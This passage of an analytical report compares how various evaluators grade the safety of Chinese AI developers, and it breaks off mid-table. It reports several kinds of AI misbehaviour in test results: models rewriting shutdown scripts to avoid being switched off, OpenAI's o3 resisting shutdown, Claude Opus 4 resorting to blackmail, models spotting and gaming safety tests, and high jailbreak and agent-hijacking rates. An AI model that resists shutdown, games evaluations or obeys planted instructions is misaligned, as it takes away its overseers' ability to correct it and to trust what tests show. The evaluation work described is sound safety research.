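The researchers had an AI agent repeat their search, which gives some idea of how much public evidence they missed. For Alibaba, the agent found more relevant information than the human team on 16 indicators, and the humans found more on another 16. A single pass through Alibaba's public documents evidently misses a lot, which is a reason to doubt that any other reviewer's file on the company is complete. A Chinese speaker on the team also did an extra round of searching for both companies. Wan and colleagues concede that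 some information may still have been harder to find through English searches, and that they may have framed some indicators in a Western way. For example, they suggest that Chinese companies may have other mechanisms for coordinating with their government.

The scores probably include an example of this. Both companies got zero for monitoring after release, and one of the seven indicators in that group is whether the developer coordinates evaluation with government bodies. Given China's pre-launch approvals, a zero on that indicator can hardly mean there is no coordination. The approvals don't explain the zeros on other indicators in the group, such as whether the developer has a bug bounty or promises not to sue outside researchers who test a model in good faith.

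Readers can conclude very little from the six-point gap between the two companies, because DeepSeek commented on its draft scores, whereas Wan and colleagues mention no such feedback from Alibaba. Corrections at the draft stage raised companies' scores by an average of 9.7 points.

Stanford's scores are easier to check than the AI Safety Index's grades. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time, and the team published the report behind each company's score. Readers can see, for example, which five items Alibaba missed when it scored zero on risks.

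### SaferAI's ratings and companies without a framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies later published. They applied 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries, to see how each company proposes to identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. In SaferAI's ratings, 0 percent means that the framework doesn't mention a principle, and 100 percent means exemplary measures (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). SaferAI found weak risk management across the industry, including at Anthropic.

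SaferAI doesn't rate DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai because they have no published framework for it to read, whereas the Future of Life Institute marked them down for not having one. A company without a framework would logically score zero on all 65 of SaferAI's criteria. Because these companies are left unrated instead, a reader who sees a low percentage for a Western company and no score for DeepSeek could easily conclude that the Western company is worse.

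Even for the companies it covers, SaferAI rates only what a framework commits them to, and a company could ignore an excellent framework.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American evaluation organisation METR, gives some reason to doubt that the format itself reflects a Western preoccupation with catastrophe. The shared elements include a timetable for evaluations, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. The risks covered vary, and Nvidia and Cohere emphasise dangers in particular domains of use instead of focusing solely on catastrophe. A Chinese developer could probably publish a framework built around the risks in China's own national standard, which others could then rate, though it might lose marks for what it left out.

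### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first major evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. According to GovCon Exec, the evaluation compared R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks ranged from software engineering to cybersecurity, and the American models did better on almost all of them.

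BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests in jailbreaking tests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. These tests use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole data.

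The 94 percent figure is good evidence that DeepSeek had done little to make that model resist determined misuse. Foreign norms can't explain it, because Chinese regulators don't want chatbots to help criminals either. It doesn't necessarily conflict with DeepSeek's respectable refusal scores elsewhere in the AI Safety Index, since a model can refuse a plain request but comply when someone disguises it.

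CAISI's third safety-related measure concerns politics. It asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in Chinese and in English, and scored how much of the Communist Party's line appeared in the answers. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives these scores:

| Model | Agreement with official Chinese narratives |
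|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.3% in Chinese, 0.9% in English |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 25.7% in Chinese, 15.9% in English |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | about 25% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B | about 14% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.4% to 3.6% |

Remler concludes that Chinese models align more closely with the party in each new generation. The figures show a large rise between two versions of R1, but they are weak evidence of a general trend. Qwen3-Next scored well below R1-0528, and the original R1 scored below the American models when questioned in English.

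This measure has the weakest connection to safety practice. A company that complies fully with China's content rules will probably score worse in CAISI's evaluation. A false answer about the Tiananmen Square massacre is still a flaw in the product, but the low mark reflects Chinese law at least as much as the developer's care.

### Later evaluations

CAISI went on to test models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the results varied more between companies than the 2025 headlines would suggest.

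CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) contains the most safety evidence. CAISI gave the model 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them in both cases, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when it worked as an agent on ten software exploit development tasks. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones.

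CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none ever succeeded. It then used an automated system that kept searching for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

Z.ai had reported no results of its own on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards. Anyone grading the company from its publications would have missed that GLM-5.2 was fairly robust against hijacking and weak on biology by American standards. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, after the Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence, so none of this affected the company's D-.

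The exploit tasks are harder to interpret than the biological questions. Much security work is useful to both attackers and defenders, and the tasks included no stated malicious purpose, so a developer might reasonably want its model to help with them. That argument weakens as models improve, because a more capable model can do more harm when it helps an attacker.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute, found the same willingness in Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the best American models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. Even one success makes the safeguards' failure a practical concern,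 because Moonshot planned to release the model with open weights.

There is less safety evidence for DeepSeek's current flagship, V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) evaluated it in April but reported only on capability and cost. The GLM-5.2 assessment apparently included V4 among its comparison models, which would mean that V4 did worse than GLM-5.2 on hijacking and biology. The 94 percent figure is for a model from May 2025 and does not describe V4.

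### Objections to CAISI's tests

The first DeepSeek evaluation came with a political message. GovCon Exec reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, lists possible risks to US national security among its main points. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* links the evaluation to the government's AI Action Plan. The Commerce Department has an interest in the outcome because the plan aims both to assess foreign AI and to secure American leadership.

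CAISI has since published results that don't serve this interest. In 2025 it found an American model 35 percent cheaper than DeepSeek's best at similar performance, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also published GLM-5.2's good results on resisting hijacking. CAISI is therefore unlikely to be deliberately distorting its measurements. Political purpose probably affects its choice of questions more. All 190 of its political questions concern China, so the low American scores show only that American models seldom repeat another government's line.

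Another worry is that CAISI could pick benchmarks on which Chinese models do badly. V4 matched American models that were about two months old by DeepSeek's own figures, but was about eight months behind by CAISI's. CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check that it was running the model correctly. Some of its tests, including the safeguard and hijacking tests used on GLM-5.2, are private, which stops developers from training on the questions but also prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement.

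The most serious problem with CAISI's comparisons is that the American results include the effect of protections around the model, which the Chinese results lack. CAISI downloads the weights of Chinese models and runs them on its own servers. It reaches the closed American models through their makers' services and, in the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, left their additional filters on. CAISI itself warns that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

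CAISI's method is fairer for studying misuse than for comparing safety training. It may even understate the danger of misuse, because people who download a model's weights can also remove its trained refusals. But some of the American models' advantage may come from the filters rather than from safety training. OpenAI's gpt-oss would be a better comparison for DeepSeek because it is also open-weight, but the headline figures from 2025 don't separate it from the other American models.

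The hijacking ratio of "12 times" needs particular caution because it depends partly on how hard the testers tried against each model. In a commentary on its own methods, CAISI describes how Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older attacks well, but the testers' success rate rose dramatically when they developed new attacks for that model. Remler cites a different comparison, in which almost 77 percent of attacks succeeded against R1 and 27 percent against OpenAI's o1-preview, a ratio of less than three. Both tests found DeepSeek more vulnerable, which is a safer conclusion than either ratio.

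### A national-security reading

In *Red Lines*, published in June 2026, Remler considers the same evidence with American security in mind. He sorts the risks of Chinese AI into three domains: physical force, belief and perception, and economic power. He also distinguishes direct use by the Chinese state from the spread of Chinese models abroad. He argues for judging absolute risk, because a model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous to the United States even if an American model could run a better one.

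Remler attributes many of the most important risks to a political system in which a company can't refuse the party's demands, so in his view no safety team can control them. He also describes Chinese AI governance as an instrument of political control. Most of his argument would still hold if DeepSeek tested every model for bioweapons risk and published the results in English. His conclusions may be sound as national-security analysis, but they can't show whether a company deserves a D or an F for its safety practice.

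Some of his narrower claims do concern practice, but here he tends to treat a lack of disclosure as proof of inaction. He notes that no Chinese technical paper mentions testing for biological risks, and concludes that developers "have done nothing to address them". Yet he also reports that Qwen3 and Kimi K2 Thinking now refuse harmful biological questions at high rates, presumably because someone trained them to. His explanation is that developers add safeguards only to fix embarrassing scores. On one benchmark, the refusal rate of Tencent's Hunyuan models fell from 98 to 6 percent between releases, and he says that such rates recovered only after public tests had exposed the problem. This suggests that developers weren't checking new models carefully before release, but also that they respond to public evidence.

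Remler likewise uses Stanford's scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba as evidence that Chinese systems are insecure. Those scores measure how much the companies disclose, and Stanford compiled them without a report from either company.

Remler is more persuasive when he complains that Western researchers have tested Chinese models too little. He points out that many of the most rigorous studies of cyber and biological risk leave them out, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications. The claim about the institute was out of date within weeks, after the joint assessment of Kimi K3. The gap in the studies can help Chinese companies as well as hurt them, because their models' worst behaviour goes unrecorded if nobody outside the company tests them. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese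 release. If the tests covered safeguards as well as capability, they would give graders evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' cooperation.

### What each source can establish

| Source | What it measures | What happens when a company publishes nothing | Can it tell poor practice from silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | Experts' judgement of what a company does and publishes | The grade usually falls | Partly. Model tests, recorded incidents and the company's own survey answers can reveal poor practice; an empty column can't. |
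| Wan and colleagues, Foundation Model Transparency Index | How much a company discloses, on 100 items | It loses a point for each missing item | No. A zero means only that the researchers found too little disclosure. |
| Stelling and colleagues, SaferAI's ratings | The content of published safety frameworks | It gets no rating | No. The ratings cover written commitments. |
| CAISI, model evaluations | Capability and, in some evaluations, refusals, resistance to hijacking or agreement with official narratives | Nothing changes, provided that CAISI can run the model | Yes for the model's behaviour, but not for the company's internal procedures. |
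| Remler, *Red Lines* | Risks to US national security from Chinese models, companies and the state | He often treats it as a sign of poor practice | Only where he relies on model tests. |

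## Comparing the grades with Concordia AI's risk monitoring

CAISI can test a model regardless of what its developer publishes, but it is part of a government that wants American AI to lead. Concordia AI does similar work in Beijing and scores Chinese and American models on the same benchmarks. When it finds the same gap as Western graders, American politics can't explain the result. Concordia AI also has its own interests, because it works with some of the developers it tests.

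### Concordia AI and its ties

Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise. It does research, hosts conferences, works on policy and offers consulting. Its founder, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's short biography *Brian TSE* (2025).

Some of Concordia AI's money comes from developers. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November. Concordia AI says that it designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that DeepSeek neither reviewed nor revised the findings, and that the two agreed in advance on a fee that didn't depend on the outcome. These terms block the most direct ways for a client to influence a result, but a consultant still has a reason to keep clients happy. Developers' fees could matter a good deal if other funding is scarce.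 EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) points out that China's broad donation figures don't show how much reaches independent researchers.

Concordia AI also works with Z.ai. In the same month as the DeepSeek assessment, it published guidance on managing the risks of open-weight models, written by five of its staff and three people from Z.ai (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). Gabriel Wagner, who gave feedback on the draft, told eWeek that Z.ai's delay of the GLM-5.3 weights was a first for a Chinese lab. He may well be right, but the remark comes from a partner of Z.ai.

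The ties to the Chinese state are looser. Concordia AI wrote an earlier risk framework with Shanghai AI Lab, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists as state-backed. It also hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 conference says the event "carries strong political backing". *People's Daily* and a newspaper of the Xinhua news agency have covered its monitoring platform, according to Concordia AI's newsletter. These ties don't show that officials influence the scores, but they do give the organisation a reason to avoid subjects that officials find sensitive. The platform's four risk domains don't include censorship or political content in any case.

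In *Op-Ed*, first published in *Time*, Tse also argued that China takes AI safety seriously and that the United States must do so too. Poor results for Chinese models would be awkward for that argument, but Concordia AI has published several.

Concordia AI's Western connections are just as close. Tse is a policy affiliate at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. He worked with Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) on *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an Oxford paper with 29 authors, including Malcolm Murray, who also worked on SaferAI's ratings. The European AI Office chose Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on qualifications for outside evaluators. When Concordia AI and a Western grader agree about a model, they have done so separately, but they learned what to look for in much the same community.

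The Western graders have commitments too. Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk.

### How the platform arrives at a Risk Index

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. It covers 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, across four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

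Concordia AI runs two kinds of benchmark in each domain. Capability benchmarks measure what a model knows or can do that might help someone cause harm. Safety benchmarks measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, withstands jailbreaks or tells the truth. The table lists some of these benchmarks, with results from the first report, which covers the third quarter of 2025.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Result |
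|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Capability: knowledge useful in cyberattacks | Best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval 2 | Capability: exploiting software vulnerabilities | Best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year |
| CyBench | Capability: hacking exercises | Best score rose from 25 to 40 in a year |
| BioLP-Bench | Capability: finding faults in laboratory protocols | Four models beat human experts |
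| LAB-Bench SeqQA | Capability: understanding DNA and protein sequences | Best model scored 71.5, against 79 for humans |
| SciKnowEval | Safety: refusing harmful biological requests | 40% of models refused more than 80% of requests; 35% refused fewer than half |
| SOSBench-Bio | Safety: refusing harmful biological requests | 15% of models refused more than 80%; 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Safety: refusing harmful chemical requests | 30% of models refused more than 80%; 25% refused fewer than 40% |
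| StrongReject | Safety: resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak | 40% of models scored above 80; 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Safety: honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

Most of these tests are Western. Meta developed CyberSecEval 2, Stanford researchers developed CyBench, and the Center for AI Safety, whose dashboard the AI Safety Index uses, helped develop WMDP and MASK. SciKnowEval, from Zhejiang University, is an exception. Concordia AI uses MASK as a fairly indirect measure of loss-of-control risk, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

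The benchmarks yield a Capability Score and a Safety Score for the model in each domain, and Concordia AI combines the two into a Risk Index. More capability raises the Index and better safety lowers it. Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 40 for safety, and model B scores 60 and 70. A gets the higher Index because it is more capable and less safe. A third model that scores 95 and 85 could do more harm than A but is much safer, so its rank depends on how much the formula lets safety offset capability.

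Concordia AI also uses a comparison that avoids this choice. It places a model on the "Risk Pareto Frontier" if no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. In the first report, most models on the frontier were reasoning models, which scored far higher on capability than other models and about the same on safety.

A developer can therefore get a low Risk Index by building either a safe model or a weak one. This is the main difference from a practice index, which gives no credit for having a less capable model. Concordia AI's approach makes sense for someone worried about the harm a model could do today. It is less suitable for judging how careful a company is, because a developer's Index rises as its models become more capable, even if its safeguards stay the same.

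The Safety Score also means less for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing requests. For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious capability thresholds before an open release, though they add that modifying and running the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Over the year before the first report, the highest Risk Index of any model rose by 50 percent in loss of control, 38 percent in biology, 31 percent in cyber offence and 17 percent in chemistry. The trends differed between developers. The Future of Life Institute published its Winter 2025 grades at about the same time, so the two sets of results are easy to compare.

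| Developer and model family | Concordia AI's finding, 2025 Q3 | AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude | Consistently low risk in all four domains | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT | Consistently low risk in all four domains | C+ |
| DeepSeek | Early rise, then decline, in cyber, biology and chemistry | D |
| Alibaba, Qwen | Early rise, then decline, in cyber, biology and chemistry | D- |
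| MiniMax | Early rise, then decline, in cyber, biology and chemistry | not graded |
| xAI, Grok | Sharp rise in loss of control | D |
| Tencent, Hunyuan | Steep rise in biology | not graded |

The result for Claude and GPT is the most informative because both families were among the most capable on the market, so weak capabilities can't explain their low risk scores. They must have done well on the safety benchmarks, and they were the only families that consistently scored above 80 on StrongReject. Concordia AI is a Chinese organisation and had reason to report good news about Chinese models, but it put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, as the Future of Life Institute did.

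The decline in the Index for DeepSeek and Qwen is good evidence that the companies were doing safety work. Each generation of models is usually more capable than the last, so a falling Index normally means that the safeguards have improved. Yet in the same months, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had so little evidence from either company that the Institute was urging both to publish basic model evaluations. The low grades therefore don't seem to reflect some of the safety work the companies were doing.

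GLM did not stand out in either direction in the first report's main findings. Like every model family except Claude and GPT, it did not consistently score above 80 on StrongReject.

The headline of Concordia AI's report on the first quarter of 2026 was that misuse safeguards were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. The Chinese developers' earlier progress fits this pattern, since the declines in risk for DeepSeek and Qwen were all in the three misuse domains. Training a model to refuse more requests, which can reduce misuse, is easier than making it honest and willing to accept correction.

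In July 2026 Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference. In an update on 12 August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The steepest rise in the first report, measured over a full year, was 50 percent. Models became much more capable in the first half of 2026, which could explain some of the difference, but the new version may also have changed the scale of the indices. Figures from the two versions can't be reliably compared until the old scores have been recalculated on the new basis. A rise across many models is also weak evidence about any one developer's safety practice, particularly if it comes mostly from greater capability.

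### The assessment that DeepSeek paid for

The November report on DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 covers individual models in more detail. Concordia AI compared that model with DeepSeek's April version of V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The comparison did not include Qwen. The tests covered the platform's four domains and a fifth, harmful manipulation.

DeepSeek's model had less dangerous capabilities than the best open-weight and proprietary models in all five domains. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. It beat human baselines on some biological benchmarks and might make certain laboratory work easier for people without the usual knowledge. Concordia AI found it substantially safer than the April version, but still clearly worse than the other models at refusing to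 persuade people on harmful topics.

Its safety performance fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the domain, when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model. CAISI, which operates in a very different political setting, had reported the same kind of weakness in DeepSeek's 2025 models, so the finding is hard to attribute to either evaluator's bias.

Concordia AI ran the tests with and without guardrails, which are protections that a provider can place around a model. Guardrails improved resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

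This helps with a problem in CAISI's tests, which compared downloaded Chinese models with American models running their makers' filters. An effect of up to 47 points is large enough that filters could explain much of the gap CAISI found, although downloaded copies of DeepSeek's model still lack that protection.

The most striking result is that, without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off. With guardrails, it did so in 12 percent. A second Chinese evaluator, Fangcun AI, had published a similar figure a month earlier. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a newer and smaller model, V4.1 Flash, disabled shutdown software in 39 percent of Fangcun's tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When the testers told it to allow the shutdown, the rate dropped to 2 percent.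 V4.1 Flash seems to have been trying to continue its task rather than defying an order, but that is still a serious fault in an agent that works unsupervised.

Fangcun received no money, computing resources or special access from DeepSeek. The two organisations tested different models, so the near-identical percentages are partly a coincidence. Still, Concordia AI's paid report is no more favourable on this point than Fangcun's unpaid one, which is some reassurance about its independence.

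Both evaluators warn that the models often appeared to recognise that they were being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. In one test, V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or may treat the scenario as a story in which its actions have no consequences, so the shutdown figures could be too low or too high. The same doubt applies to any fall in the Risk Index from 2026 onwards, since a model could score better on safety only because it has become better at spotting the benchmark.

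### What the assessment could change in DeepSeek's grade

The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F for Risk Assessment after finding no dangerous-capability evaluations for V4. Concordia AI's assessment covers, at least partly, all five areas in which the Institute looks for such evaluations. The assessment's section on loss of control is relevant to automated AI research and scheming because it covers whether the model can improve itself and whether it can act covertly over long periods. Reviewers for the Institute's next edition will have evidence in areas where they previously had none.

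They may not give it full credit. The Institute's indicator covers testing before release, and Concordia AI published its report more than three months after the date in the model's name. The report also includes a comparison with GLM 5.3, which Z.ai announced only in August, so the work was probably unfinished when DeepSeek released the model. Testing at that stage can inform users and the next version, but it can't prevent a bad release or, when the weights are public, reverse one.

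Concordia AI also had limited access to DeepSeek's model. In its Winter 2025 evidence on outside testing, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies with the EU's code of practice, under which evaluators should get adequate access to a model, for example to its internal activations and to versions with the fewest safety measures. Concordia AI tested the model without guardrails, which covers part of that access, but only as a black box through the API.

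Still, DeepSeek paid an outsider to look for severe risks and let the outsider publish unflattering results. This is itself a safety practice, which Z.ai said it had not followed before releasing GLM-5. The evidence does not show what DeepSeek did with the findings, or whether any result would have led it to hold a model back.

### Where model tests and practice grades part company

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) provides another check on the Western practice grades. Its dashboard also uses model tests to grade developers, organised around the systemic risks in the EU's code, and covers the same nine companies as the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index.

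| Developer | Dashboard grade, from model tests | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B | C |
| xAI | C+ | F |
| Z.ai | C+ | D- |
| Google | C | C |
| Alibaba | C | D- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | F+ | F |

The top two companies and the bottom two are the same in both columns. DeepSeek stays second from last even when missing disclosures no longer count against it, and Concordia AI's jailbreak results also support a low ranking. Missing documents therefore can't be the only reason for its low standing.

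On model tests, Z.ai ranks level with xAI and ahead of Google, and Alibaba ranks level with Google, but the AI Safety Index puts both Chinese companies far behind Google. Most of that difference must come from what the companies do and publish around their models. The test rankings need some caution, because the dashboard marks models down for correctly answering questions about hazardous knowledge, which favours less capable models. Its measures of loss of control also include forced-choice questions about whether a model wants power or survival, and the answers are a poor guide to how the model behaves as an agent.

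xAI shows the opposite danger, that a practice grade can hide a deteriorating model. In Winter 2025 its overall score in the AI Safety Index was slightly higher than DeepSeek's, helped by a D+ for its safety framework. Concordia AI was reporting a sharp rise in Grok's loss-of-control risk at about the same time. A reader who compared only the two overall scores would have thought xAI the slightly more careful company.

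Concordia AI's coverage of China is also wider. The AI Safety Index has never graded MiniMax or Tencent, so the steep rise in biological risk from Tencent's Hunyuan models does not appear in it. Selecting only companies near the top of a leaderboard leaves out developers whose models are capable enough to be dangerous and whose safeguards nobody in the West is grading.

### Company practice outside the tests

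A Risk Index does not reflect whether a company has a safety framework, protects whistleblowers, reports incidents or tells the public what it found. A developer could dismiss its whole safety team after a release, and its score would stay the same until its next model.

Four of the six domains in the AI Safety Index concern such matters, and they make up two thirds of a company's overall score. If the reviewers had given Z.ai an A for both Risk Assessment and Current Harms, the domains where model tests matter most, its overall score would have risen from 0.88 to between 1.7 and 2.0, which is a C-. Even excellent results from Concordia AI therefore could not have raised Z.ai to the level of the leading companies.

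Concordia AI's annual *State of AI Safety in China* surveys the country's research and governance but does not grade companies. The 2026 edition came out in July with an interactive website. Concordia AI also counts papers on frontier AI safety by Chinese researchers. The count reached 57 in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes. University research groups produce much of this work. The growth shows that the expertise exists in China, but it is weak evidence that DeepSeek or Alibaba applies it before releasing a model.

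The newsletter is more useful on individual companies. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI reported on Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi, and DeepSeek's measures against reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. All of these reports appeared after the Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence in June. However, they cover particular measures, not how well a company manages risk as a whole. Nobody in China appears to publish regular grades for overall risk management, so the Western practice indexes can't be checked against a direct Chinese counterpart.

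## Comparing the grades with tests by Chinese state-linked institutes

CAICT, the ministry think tank, and Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute, both test Chinese AI models for safety. CAICT usually does not disclose which model got which result, while Shanghai AI Lab names the models and compares Chinese ones with Western ones.

### CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT has run third-party evaluations of AI since 2018, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the American and British AI safety institutes. Companies volunteer for its evaluations, probably in part because a good score helps them sell their products.

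CAICT describes its AI Safety Benchmark in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance. It launched the benchmark with more than 30 other organisations. The benchmark has over a million test items and uses more than 20 attack methods, including prompt injection. The items cover over 30 types of risk under three headings: fundamental prohibitions (底线红线), data security and social ethics.

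The first round, in April 2024, also looked for possible signs of loss of control. Its topics included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT's published update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. All 15 models in the results ChinAI describes had hallucination rates above 10 percent.

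CAICT's governance report gives its hallucination figures without naming any model. It does name American models when it repeats other people's findings, such as OpenAI's o3 resisting shutdown in 7 of 100 tests and Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail in 84 percent of runs of one experiment. These findings were already public, so CAICT risked little by repeating them, but its readers still learn more about the dangerous behaviour of particular American models than about the Chinese models that CAICT itself tests.

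### The test of 15 coding models

CAICT's most useful evidence on the three companies comes from its July 2025 tests of nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Z.ai's GLM models and two of DeepSeek's. All 15 were open models for writing code, so CAICT could have tested them without the developers' help. It published the full results that November.

The coding test bank contains more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. CAICT started from pieces of real open-source code and used 13 attack methods to turn them into malicious instructions. Concordia AI explains that the tests covered both malfunctions, such as faulty or invented code, and misuse, such as writing malware. The models had three kinds of task:

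- In text-to-code tasks, a user describes a program and the model writes it. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. Against advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time.
- In code-to-code tasks, the model rewrites existing code. The models resisted malicious rewriting 53.7 percent of the time.
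- In code-to-text tasks, the model explains code. The models made errors, but CAICT considered the potential for misuse lower.

CAICT rated one model's risk "controllable", three low, nine medium and two high. The English summaries don't give the cut-offs between these levels. On average, CAICT found high risks in the text-to-code tests, which suggests that models were rated in the upper levels mainly because they wrote attack code when asked.

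ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymised most of its results, but only four models were rated low or controllable risk. Alibaba had nine in the test, so at least five Qwen models must have been rated medium or high risk. The totals don't support a similar conclusion about the other two companies. All four GLM models could have been in the two safest levels, or both high-risk models could have been DeepSeek's.

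These results are good evidence of weak safeguards. A model that gives an amateur working attack code in a third of attempts has a fault by almost anyone's standards. But CAICT tested no American models, so the results can't show whether Chinese developers were worse than their competitors. The tested models also date from mid-2025, and all three companies have since replaced them.

### The 2026 tests

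In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which the newsletter *AI Safety in China* calls the most comprehensive overhaul so far. The new parts cover frontier risks (such as deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields), risks in industries such as energy and finance, and the safety of AI agents. As described, the benchmark now tests for much of what the Future of Life Institute looks for in its Risk Assessment domain.

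The tests that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of this framework. Companies could register for tests in June and July, and CAICT would then issue certificates and publicise the results. ChinAI's examples include tests of coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for developing large models. None concerns biological weapons or loss of control.

CAICT does not appear to have published scores for named companies from this round. A certificate identifies its holder but may show only that a product passed, and a company that failed has no reason to disclose the result. A single pass mark could also easily hide uneven performance. In the first results of 2026, which covered AI agents that run on users' own devices, the agents rarely produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks reliably.

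CAICT has occasionally named a model it tested. It tested DeepSeek's R1 jointly with the financial technology company Ant Group and found that 6 percent of the model's reasoning processes touched on "sensitive categories", which it called a new type of content security risk. R1 shows users its reasoning, so a filter that checks only the final answer could miss such material.

### Shanghai AI Lab's yellow and red lines

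Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a non-governmental organisation, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. It resembles Western developers' safety frameworks, but neither organisation can make DeepSeek or Alibaba follow it.

A red line in the framework marks an outcome that nobody should tolerate. A yellow line is an early warning, based on a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. To judge how close a model is, evaluators consider where people would use it, who or what might cause the harm, and which of the model's capabilities would make the harm possible. The lines divide models into three zones:

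- A green-zone model is suitable for routine use with continuous monitoring.
- A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment.
- For a red-zone model, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied these zones to 18 models in July 2025. Two were from DeepSeek, six were from Alibaba, and the other ten were from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. None were from Z.ai.

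| Risk area | Result for the 18 models |
|---|---|
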